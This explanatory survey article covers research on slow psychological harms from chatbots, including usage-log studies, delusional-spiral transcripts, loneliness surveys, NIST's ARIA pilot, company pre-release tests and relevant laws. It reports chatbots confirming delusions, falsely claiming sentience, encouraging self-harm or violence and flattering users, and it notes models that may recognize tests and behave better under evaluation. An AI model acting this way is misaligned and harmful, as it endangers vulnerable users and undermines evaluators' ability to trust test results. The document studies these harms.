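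The study compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, who had been among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

OpenAI could also follow the same accounts for up to three months. For each person and each sign, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained it. Most lines were flat or falling, and a few rose. This is mildly reassuring, but people had entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some might have calmed down afterwards anyway. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life, such as a divorce, caused a line to rise.

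The researchers also surveyed users in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses. Even among heavy users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers had both survey answers and enough conversations in English for about 400 people, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This agreement between two separate measures is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. However, people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it may have missed some users of voice mode, which was at first available only on phones.

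OpenAI later looked for more serious problems. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced changes to the model and estimated how many users were in distress. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes the estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. According to The Decoder, about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicide or self-harm, and about 0.15% show signs of emotional dependence. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the psychosis or mania group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI calls the figures rough, and the groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

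*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often a conversation might leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgments that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

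About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false belief, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second at these rates.

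These are rates of risk, and signs that something had actually gone wrong were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user seemed to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot, and people who still hold a false belief don't see a reason to regret it. That is a good reason to think they missed cases, but a classifier can also count cases that aren't there, so the true rates could be lower.

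The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships stayed just as risky.

### What a small percentage means

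Any service with 800 million users will have some who are psychotic or manic, so the figure of 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have been just as ill without it.

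Even so, if the chatbot made things worse for only one in 100 of them, that would be 5,600 people. Company logs are one of the few sources researchers could use to study many such people at once.

A weekly percentage also doesn't show how long the trouble lasts. If the same 560,000 people show signs every week, the total for a year is 560,000, but if they are different people each week, it is about 29 million. Seeing the same people every week would suggest long illness, while seeing different people would suggest brief episodes or false alarms. OpenAI could investigate this by following accounts over time, as it did for voice users. It could then check which people with no signs in their first month developed them later, which would address slow harm much more directly.

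If OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.1%, more than the company's whole estimate for psychosis and mania. A classifier may also miss people who use euphemisms for suicide, so estimates could be too high or too low.

Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because the classifier could rate a conversation as severe when a person would call it moderate. The 0.076% depends on the distinction between those two levels. Some mistakes were visible in the summaries. When the researchers looked for users who treated Claude as their master, the classifier also picked out users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

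Changes over time are also hard to explain. In conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust chatbots with more personal questions. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. They also found that users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits OpenAI's experience with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and it means that user satisfaction is poor evidence of safety.

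Privacy rules restricted the researchers in the Claude study to single transcripts, which is the study's most important limitation for harm that builds up over months. In most groups of conversations involving false beliefs, they saw the belief grow during the conversation, but they couldn't see whether the same person came back the next day with a stronger version of it.

### Nineteen cases of delusion

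Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, instead examined a few people closely. They obtained the transcripts of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, either from them or from their families. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The transcripts contain 391,562 messages in total, and some people had exchanged tens of thousands within months.

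The researchers read samples of the transcripts and drew up 28 categories of behaviour, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. They then used a language model to check every message for these behaviours. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as falsely claiming or implying sentience.

In the transcripts, users and chatbots encouraged each other. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. One person started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that one of the characters was sentient. Others developed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. A test that starts every conversation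 afresh would miss that behaviour.

Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's affection kept people talking. But someone with a free evening who feels attached to the chatbot is likely both to write affectionately and to stay longer, and researchers can't separate these explanations using the transcripts.

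Some replies were bad enough for an ordinary test to catch. In the 69 cases where users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, they encouraged the user about a third of the time. (One passage of the paper gives 17%, but that seems to be the figure for discouraging violence.) One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

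None of this shows how common such spirals are. Nobody knows whether these 19 people come from a total of 200 or 200,000, because nobody has counted everyone who might have volunteered. The researchers also left out transcripts without signs of delusion, so all 19 were bound to contain them. Collecting 1,900 transcripts in the same way would give a much more detailed picture of how a spiral develops, but it still wouldn't show how often spirals occur.

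The study also has no comparison group. In 18 of the 19 transcripts, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. This would be a useful warning sign only if it rarely happened to equally heavy users who came to no harm. Researchers could check by collecting transcripts from those users.

The cases can prove that something happens at all and suggest what to look for elsewhere. They can also supply material for tests, as similar transcripts did for DelusionEval. Journalists had investigated and corroborated the events in some of the stories, but Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses, and the transcripts often didn't cover everything a person had said to chatbots.

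Psychiatric records could fill part of that gap. Moore and colleagues cite a review in which Olsen and colleagues searched a large collection of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Unlike a support group, a clinic knows how many patients it has. But a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it and the psychiatrist thinks it worth writing down.

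The team's checks also give reason to be cautious about the company figures. Two researchers read every message that the language model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. The model's agreement with people about whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was close to chance, and people didn't agree very well with each other either.

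### Does loneliness lead to chatbot use, or the reverse?

Heavy chatbot users may be lonelier on average because lonely people turn to chatbots, because chatbots make people lonelier, or because something else, such as depression or a move to a new city, causes both the loneliness and the heavy use. Finding that heavy users are lonelier doesn't help us choose between these explanations.

Joining surveys to chat logs describes users better but doesn't solve this problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions*, which shares its main title with the Elon University survey. They combined transcripts with users' own accounts of the relationship and a standard well-being questionnaire (Stanford University, 2026). Of more than 1,000 users, under 12% mainly wanted companionship, yet about half described the chatbot as a friend or partner (PhillyVoice,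 2026). A survey that asked only about motives would have missed most of these relationships.

People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports a correlation of −0.47 when companionship was their main reason for use, but notes that the data can't show which came first. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions also had lower well-being. This finding supports no more than the headline's "may worsen", because people with few friends and a lot of distress are also the most likely to look for support wherever they can get it.

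Comparing people who chose voice with people who chose text can mislead. In OpenAI's data, signs of emotional use were mostly three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when Phang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these signs. They conclude that people who wanted an emotional conversation had chosen voice.

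Measuring the same people repeatedly can at least show what came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn did this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the 12-month survey mentioned earlier. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that participants in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia answered up to four surveys, four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially. Increased chatbot use was followed by greater emotional isolation at the next survey, and people who felt more isolated also tended to report more social chatbot use four months later.

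Knowing the order of events helps researchers avoid the simplest mistake, which is to treat loneliness that came before chatbot use as a result of it. Researchers can also adjust for earlier loneliness, as Fang and colleagues did, by using both earlier loneliness and chatbot use to predict later loneliness. This adjustment works well only if the survey measures loneliness accurately.

For example, suppose that people's loneliness never changes and that chatbot use has no effect on it. Suppose also that a survey score consists of a person's true loneliness plus an equal amount of random error, and that chatbot use consists of true loneliness plus an equal amount of variation from unrelated habits. With everything measured from its average, the best prediction of the second score is then

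second score = ⅓ × first score + ⅓ × chatbot use

Chatbot use seems to matter as much as earlier loneliness, even though it has no effect. It predicts the second score because it reflects some of the true loneliness that the inaccurate first score did not capture. Answers to a single question about isolation are likely to contain a lot of random error.

If researchers survey the same people several times, they can instead compare each person's loneliness and chatbot use with that person's usual levels. Someone who is always lonely and always uses chatbots a lot contributes nothing to the result, because neither changes. This removes the effect of anything stable, such as personality or a lifelong lack of friends, but not the effect of things that change. For example, someone who becomes depressed in March might start talking to a chatbot in April and stop seeing friends in June. The surveys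 would show more chatbot use followed by more isolation, even if the chatbot didn't contribute to the isolation.

Folk and Dunn asked about life events, including breakups, moves and becoming a parent, to allow for some of these changes. A breakup tended to precede a loss of social connection, but not an increase in chatbot use, so breakups probably don't explain the result. Depression that develops gradually is harder to capture because it has no clear start date. The questions also covered the previous four months as a whole. If loneliness and chatbot use affect each other from one day to the next, surveys this far apart will miss most of the sequence.

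In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains why chatbot use had no significant effect on the survey's broader measure of social connection by saying she wouldn't expect it to reshape people's whole view of themselves. This is plausible, but a measure that changes easily will also pick up brief bad periods unrelated to chatbots, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that chatbots caused the first.

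Only 979 of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey completed all four, and the missing answers add to the uncertainty. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Their results make it more credible that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other, but they don't establish that chatbots cause loneliness. That would take an experiment that assigns people different amounts of use, and the trial by Fang and colleagues did not assign amounts.

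### Doctors before and after AI

Records of people's work can show whether they lose skills, because many professions measured performance long before AI arrived. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The study measured performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). The AI was a tool that assisted with these examinations, not a chatbot.

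Four Polish centres introduced the tool at the end of 2021. After that, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, examinations were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI assistance. The researchers looked at the unassisted examinations to see how well the doctors did on their own. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

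HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives the drop a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Treating all 1,443 examinations as independent gives this interval, but the same 19 doctors carried them out. If a few doctors got much worse while others didn't change, the real uncertainty is greater. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

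Doctors had AI assistance at randomly chosen times, so they couldn't have kept it for the difficult patients. But the main comparison is between two periods, and patients could have differed in other ways or the centres could have become busier over the winter. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to rule out these explanations.

The drop also came quickly. The study ended in March 2022, about three months after the tool arrived, and experts seem unlikely to forget how to recognize an adenoma that fast. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to the tool pointing things out. This would still be bad for patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. Measuring the same doctors again after some months without AI would help distinguish the two.

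This is still some of the best evidence of its kind, because the outcome matters to patients and doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. It is hard to study chatbots and private life the same way, because nobody kept a monthly record of how often people phoned their friends before ChatGPT arrived.

### Who can see the records?

Companies hold the most useful records and decide what to publish, apart from what the law requires them to report. Many of the methods are available to outside researchers. Phang and colleagues released the instructions for their classifiers, as did Sharma and colleagues, and Moore and colleagues released their categories and software. Anyone can apply these tools to transcripts that volunteers provide. But outsiders can't apply them to all of ChatGPT's traffic to check the 0.07% figure or find out whether it has changed since October 2025.

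Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymous records of psychological harm with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The records would include borderline cases, which could reveal early warning signs. They also ask companies to publish safety results, whether good or bad. The repositories would provide far more than 19 cases, but if they contained only bad outcomes, they could not show how common the harm is, and neither can the 19 transcripts. To learn that, researchers would also need a random sample of ordinary users and the total number of users.

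Long chat records are also hard to anonymize. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year has probably described their job, family and illnesses, and a colleague might recognize them even without a name. They have probably also described a partner or parent who never agreed to be in the data. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details and won't release the full transcripts, which protects the participants but prevents other researchers from fully checking the work.

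A company could share a classifier's labels instead of the text of conversations. For each user who agreed, it might provide a weekly count of conversations with signs of dependence, linked to the user's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI has already linked survey answers to labels internally, so this is technically possible. But labels alone would hide the classifier's mistakes. Moore and colleagues found that 51 of the 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts were false alarms, which they could tell only because two people read the messages.

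Some users could let researchers read a sample of their conversations, which would show how often the classifier is wrong. But those users would probably differ from other users, as volunteers for trials differ from people who don't volunteer.

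## What do developers, institutes and regulators test for now?

Chatbot companies now test new models for emotional reliance and delusion as well as dangerous knowledge, though mostly without human participants. Government bodies in the US and the UK have run tests in which people use chatbots, and some laws contain rules about long use. The US project is the best documented.

### NIST's pilot

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, started the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. ARIA tests each application at three levels. In model testing the application receives scripted prompts, in red teaming people try to break its safeguards, and in field testing people use it for an ordinary purpose. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST division chief Mark Przybocki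 says human testers can reveal effects that nobody knew about in advance.

In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report that five organisations voluntarily submitted seven applications to the pilot. NIST (2024) had explained beforehand that it doesn't choose which systems to test and tests only those their owners submit. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the results for oversight or certification, so a bad score couldn't keep a product off the market.

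The applications performed up to three tasks. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot discusses a series without revealing anything beyond the episode the viewer has reached. Meal Planner suggests food that fits the user's diet, and Pathfinder plans a trip. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses these tasks as harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. A chatbot that reveals spoilers may also reveal information about dangerous biological materials. Meal Planner stands in for the risk that an application serves some groups of people worse than others, and Pathfinder for the risk that it states falsehoods confidently. An application breaks a guardrail if it reveals something it should withhold or withholds something it should reveal.

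Model testing followed a short script. The materials NIST (2025) published contain three prompts about the series *Friends*, eight about a Fourth of July barbecue and five about a trip to Baltimore. Red teamers tried to make the applications fail, for example by getting Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers asked about a series, meal or trip of their own choosing. NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* told them to behave as they normally would.

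*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes questionnaire answers from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. After each task, the field testers rated the application on seven-point scales, such as unhelpful to helpful and machinelike to humanlike. They also said whether they trusted it and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

### Judging and combining the results

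Trained annotators read 508 conversations from the pilot and answered questions about them. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure. NIST did not tell annotators which level a conversation came from, though a red teamer's tricks would often reveal it. Annotators had to judge only the text, without guessing at the user's motives.

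Even so, the judgments were difficult. Four annotators made 964 judgments about whether an application had broken a guardrail. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, couldn't tell in 111 cases, and gave no verdict in the rest because of their answer to an earlier question. NIST also gives calibrated totals of 49 yes and 218 no. Failures made up 29% of the clear verdicts in the first set and 18% in the second. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. If trained people struggle to decide whether a chatbot spoiled a television series, they will probably find it harder to decide whether one is making someone dependent.

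Greenberg and colleagues converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. In field testing of one meal planner, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the users' was 2.03, which averaged to a field-testing score of 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, not their average, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another.

The published examples cover three applications, each on a different task:

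| | Travel planner | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing, annotators only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users only | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each combines a different application with a different task. Comparisons within a column also need care. The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from scripted prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues note that its high scores there come from small samples. They had not yet worked out how to measure the uncertainty in any of these scores.

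### What the field testers noticed

Each of the three levels of testing produced the highest score for one application, so leaving out any of them would have lowered one overall score. Field testing made the biggest difference to the TV application because users gave it a median score of 5.00 for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, though they gave it 0 for revealing spoilers. If the conversion to the ten-point scale was linear, 5 is the midpoint, so the typical tester was neutral on the first three points and strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers.

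The application may have withheld so much to protect the plot that it wasn't much use. The annotators recorded some broken guardrails in these conversations, but those could include cases where the application withheld permitted information. A red teamer trying to extract spoilers has little reason to notice that ordinary answers are incomplete. NIST's red-teaming questionnaire also had no questions about completeness or satisfaction, so some of the field-testing findings came from asking different questions.

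The meal planner showed the opposite pattern, scoring much worse on scripted prompts than with field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators saw, that the application may handle automated single prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble what people ask a meal planner. The third explanation is easy to believe, since one scripted prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

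The annotators' scores help separate these explanations. Annotators gave the meal planner 6.30 on the scripted prompts but 3.56 on the field testers' conversations. Users missing faults can't explain that 2.74-point drop, because annotators gave both scores. Missed faults could explain some of the gap between users and annotators, since users rated the application's risk 1.53 points lower. These comparisons are rough because annotators answered extra questions about the field conversations, and users and annotators answered different questions.

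Annotators gave all three applications nearly the same ratings for superfluous information, 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing and 4.69 in red teaming. Three different applications are unlikely to be so similar, and the whole pilot had only 65 annotations in the category that includes this question, so I would not read much into the difference between field testing and red teaming here.

The pilot is best seen as a demonstration that the three levels can disagree and that a disagreement can point to a fault. Its 19 field testers are too few to estimate how often people encounter problems. If a chatbot harmed one user in 20, there would be about a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that it harmed none of the 19.

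### How long the field testers used the applications

Field testing in the pilot did not involve sustained use. Before each of the three tasks, each tester had a conversation on a topic of their choice. They then exchanged messages on the task until they felt they had the information they needed. The instructions did not ask testers to return on later days and set no minimum or maximum time, so a tester could have completed a task in a few minutes.

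The rules also allowed an application to adapt to a user only within a session, and NIST had to be able to reset it to the same starting state for the next. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues wrote in a footnote to the plan that modelling users over time was outside ARIA's scope but important for future evaluations. Some of the suspected harms depend on a chatbot's memory of earlier sessions, so ARIA's rules excluded a likely cause of those harms as well as the time they need to develop.

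The programme's designers chose this simplification because a common starting state makes the applications easier to compare. They knew about slow harms. Schwartz and colleagues mention an assistant that seems helpful at first but gradually affects its users' decision-making skills or privacy. One of their annotation categories covers the style of a chatbot's replies, partly because users may feel a relationship with it or come to depend on it. But the pilot scored only one quality, whether the application was valid and reliable, although the design document set out four.

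NIST could adapt the method by letting the applications keep their memory, inviting the same testers back each week for three months, and asking about their sleep, friendships and ability to manage without the chatbot. The evaluation plan already provides for field tests with several thousand people. But repeated use of a meal planner would reveal little about emotional dependence, so NIST would need a task that people find personal. It would also need a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot had caused any change.

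*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an October 2024 exercise that recruited red teamers from among the pilot's 30 highest scorers to attack office software from four AI model owners.

### The UK's Human Influence team

The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, has a Human Influence team that studies how AI changes people's attitudes and behaviour. According to *Research Assistant*, a 2026 job advertisement from the institute, the team is meant to measure the effects of advanced models on users, identify risks to people's agency and wellbeing, and develop ways to reduce them. Its research topics include persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy, advice and emotional relationships with AI.

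This is closer to testing for slow harm than anything in ARIA's pilot, and the team uses stronger methods. Many of its projects are experiments in which people talk with a model, including large randomised trials. The advertisement mentions a very large study of persuasion, another on how people use and follow personal advice from chatbots, and a third on how human-like AI encourages people to form relationships with it. It describes only the last as following people over time.

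The institute also offers its staff access to several advanced models before release, so the team could in principle start a trial before a model's public release. But a four-week trial would have to fit into the time the developer allows before launch, and the institute has no legal power to delay a release. Its studies are more likely to influence how developers build and test the next model than to stop the current one from being released.

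### What companies test before release

In October 2025, six months after its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The GPT-5.1 system card, published the following month, reported scores for both. These tests use difficult prompts or conversations, and an automated grader decides whether the model's reply is acceptable.

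In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025), Anthropic reported results for two models on single messages and longer conversations. When a single message showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately about 99% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 about 97%. In longer conversations, the figures were 86% and 56%. Testing only single messages would have missed most of the difference between the models. Both models are now old, but the comparison is good evidence that developers need to test whole conversations.

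Anthropic's system cards also report multi-turn tests in which a simulated user talks with Claude and a grading model checks the replies for flattery or encouragement of delusions. Like OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance, these have no human participants. They are useful for finding emergent failures, but they share the weaknesses of other tests that use simulated users and automated graders.

Another weakness is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI mentions this "evaluation awareness" as a limitation of the alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which check whether the model behaves as OpenAI intends. A model that can recognize these tests might also recognize a simulated user who becomes deluded on a preset schedule, and behave better than it would with a real user.

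### Could a bad result stop a release?

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that a bad sycophancy result could stop a launch. But the promise didn't include a score at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back, so the decision remained a matter of judgment.

The companies' rules for catastrophic risks are more formal. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reached the "High" level in one of these areas needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them during development too. The revision dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had tracked. Neither version had a level for emotional dependence.

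According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore isolated the model more strictly, monitored everything it did, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. The company also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards, including over longer interactions.

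OpenAI continues to monitor Astra after release for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have the model use tools, even though this takes significant computing power. Monitoring for signs of users' growing dependence would raise harder privacy questions, because it would mean following a person rather than a model. But OpenAI already labelled conversations automatically and followed accounts for up to three months in its study with MIT, so the main obstacle isn't technical.

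Google DeepMind came closer to a formal threshold for psychological effects in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A chatbot that makes a lonely person slightly lonelier each month, without anyone misusing it, would not reach that threshold.

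A reasonable defence of this difference is that nobody has shown what score on a test of emotional reliance corresponds to harm in real users. A company that set a threshold anyway might hold back a harmless model or approve a harmful one with too much confidence. But thresholds for dangerous capabilities also involve a lot of judgment, and companies adopted them before the measurements were settled. Companies could at least commit to investigating further, or to releasing a model in stages, when it scores clearly worse than its predecessor.

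### Laws that bear on long use

None of the main legal measures requires a company to follow its users for months, but each is relevant to long-term use. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services.

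When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours of continuing use that they should take a break and that it isn't human. This rule may help with very long sessions, but it does nothing for a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night, or 730 hours a year, because no single session is long enough to trigger the reminder.

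From 1 July 2027, chatbot operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The referral counts will be among the first figures of this kind that companies have to disclose by law. They will be hard to interpret on their own, because referrals could rise with more users, better detection or more distress. They would be much more informative alongside the number of users and an estimate of how many cases the chatbot missed.

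In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The orders went to Alphabet, Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Among other things, the commission asked how they measure, test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, before and after release. It can compel answers that outside researchers could not get, including unpublished results.

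The orders themselves don't require any company to change its product, because they used a power that lets the commission study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can also be slow. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in the middle of 2029. By then, companies would have replaced the models it covered many times.

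The European Union's AI Act has the broadest prohibition. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The Act's introductory text says that the harm may accumulate over time, so a regulator wouldn't have to trace it to a single reply. The regulator would still need evidence that the system materially distorted behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely, which is what is hardest to establish for slow harms. A chatbot that causes dependence only by being pleasant and always available might not count as manipulative.

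Developers of the most capable general models have separate duties under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess, but describes it in terms of large populations or powerful decision-makers. That description fits a campaign to sway an election better than one person's growing attachment to a chatbot. The code also calls for developers to monitor their models after release, and regulators could use this provision to ask for evidence from months of real use. The Act gave the European Commission powers to enforce these duties from August 2026.

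## What research programmes have been proposed, and can they keep up with new models?

Regulators who want evidence from months of real use would have to ask for studies that mostly don't exist yet. Several groups have proposed designs for such studies, which differ in the harms they cover and in how far they rely on a person's messages to judge how that person is doing. Under any of these plans, a year-long study may report on a model that its developer has already withdrawn.

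### Plans for studying users

Ibrahim and colleagues criticize current tests and give three principles for better ones. The first is to build realistic scenarios around what the user wants and how they work with the model. A user may intend harm, be harmed, or accidentally harm someone else, for example by trusting a model's biased judgment of a job applicant.

The second principle is to measure effects on people. Researchers would write down how they suspect a property of the model affects its behaviour, and how that behaviour changes the user. They would then vary the behaviour and measure the change in the user. They could use questionnaires, for example about how much people regret a decision, or record actions, such as whether people follow the model's advice. The third principle is to choose between live volunteers, chat logs and simulated users according to how much realism, control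 and protection a question needs.

These principles would help someone design a study, but running it for months also requires a suitable platform. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that existing research platforms mostly support single sessions. They want platforms that can follow the same people securely over long periods.

Mitchell and colleagues ask language model developers to supply three things the researchers found lacking: measures of users, long-term data, and training methods that use both. They would like software to estimate users' loneliness or dependence from their messages instead of relying on weekly questionnaires. They would also borrow mathematics that clinical researchers use to describe mental disorders as loops of symptoms that reinforce each other. Suppose the share of one user's messages that express hopelessness goes from 6% to 7%, 8% and 9% over four weeks, while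 another's goes from 2% to 3%, 5% and 9%. Both reach 9%, but the second user's share is accelerating, which may call for earlier help.

The weak point is estimating people's state of mind from their text. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the scoring software can be inaccurate unless researchers validate it, and that many of the underlying questionnaires have a Western bias.

Psychiatrists are even more wary of relying on text. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) observe that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They therefore propose asking people after each short conversation how certain they are of the belief they discussed, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are, and how strong their urge to continue is. Researchers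 would then find out how those people slept that night and what they did afterwards.

Morrin and colleagues also want clinicians to report episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part. Patients who consented would donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. The aim is to move "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". To do that, clinics would also have to ask about chatbot use in patients who came in for other reasons. Like the 19 transcripts described earlier, a register of suspected cases alone would not show how many similar users stayed well.

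Psychiatry has little evidence on whether chatbots cause psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on "AI psychosis", of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented cases. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* proposes a full path from emotional vulnerability to delusion, but acknowledges that it relies on case reports and theory. It calls for longitudinal studies and population surveys to establish whether chatbots cause psychosis, how often, and in whom.

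### Misuse and effects on society

A different programme measures harm that users do to others. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to report "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm with existing tools. Their measure is a ratio:

*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

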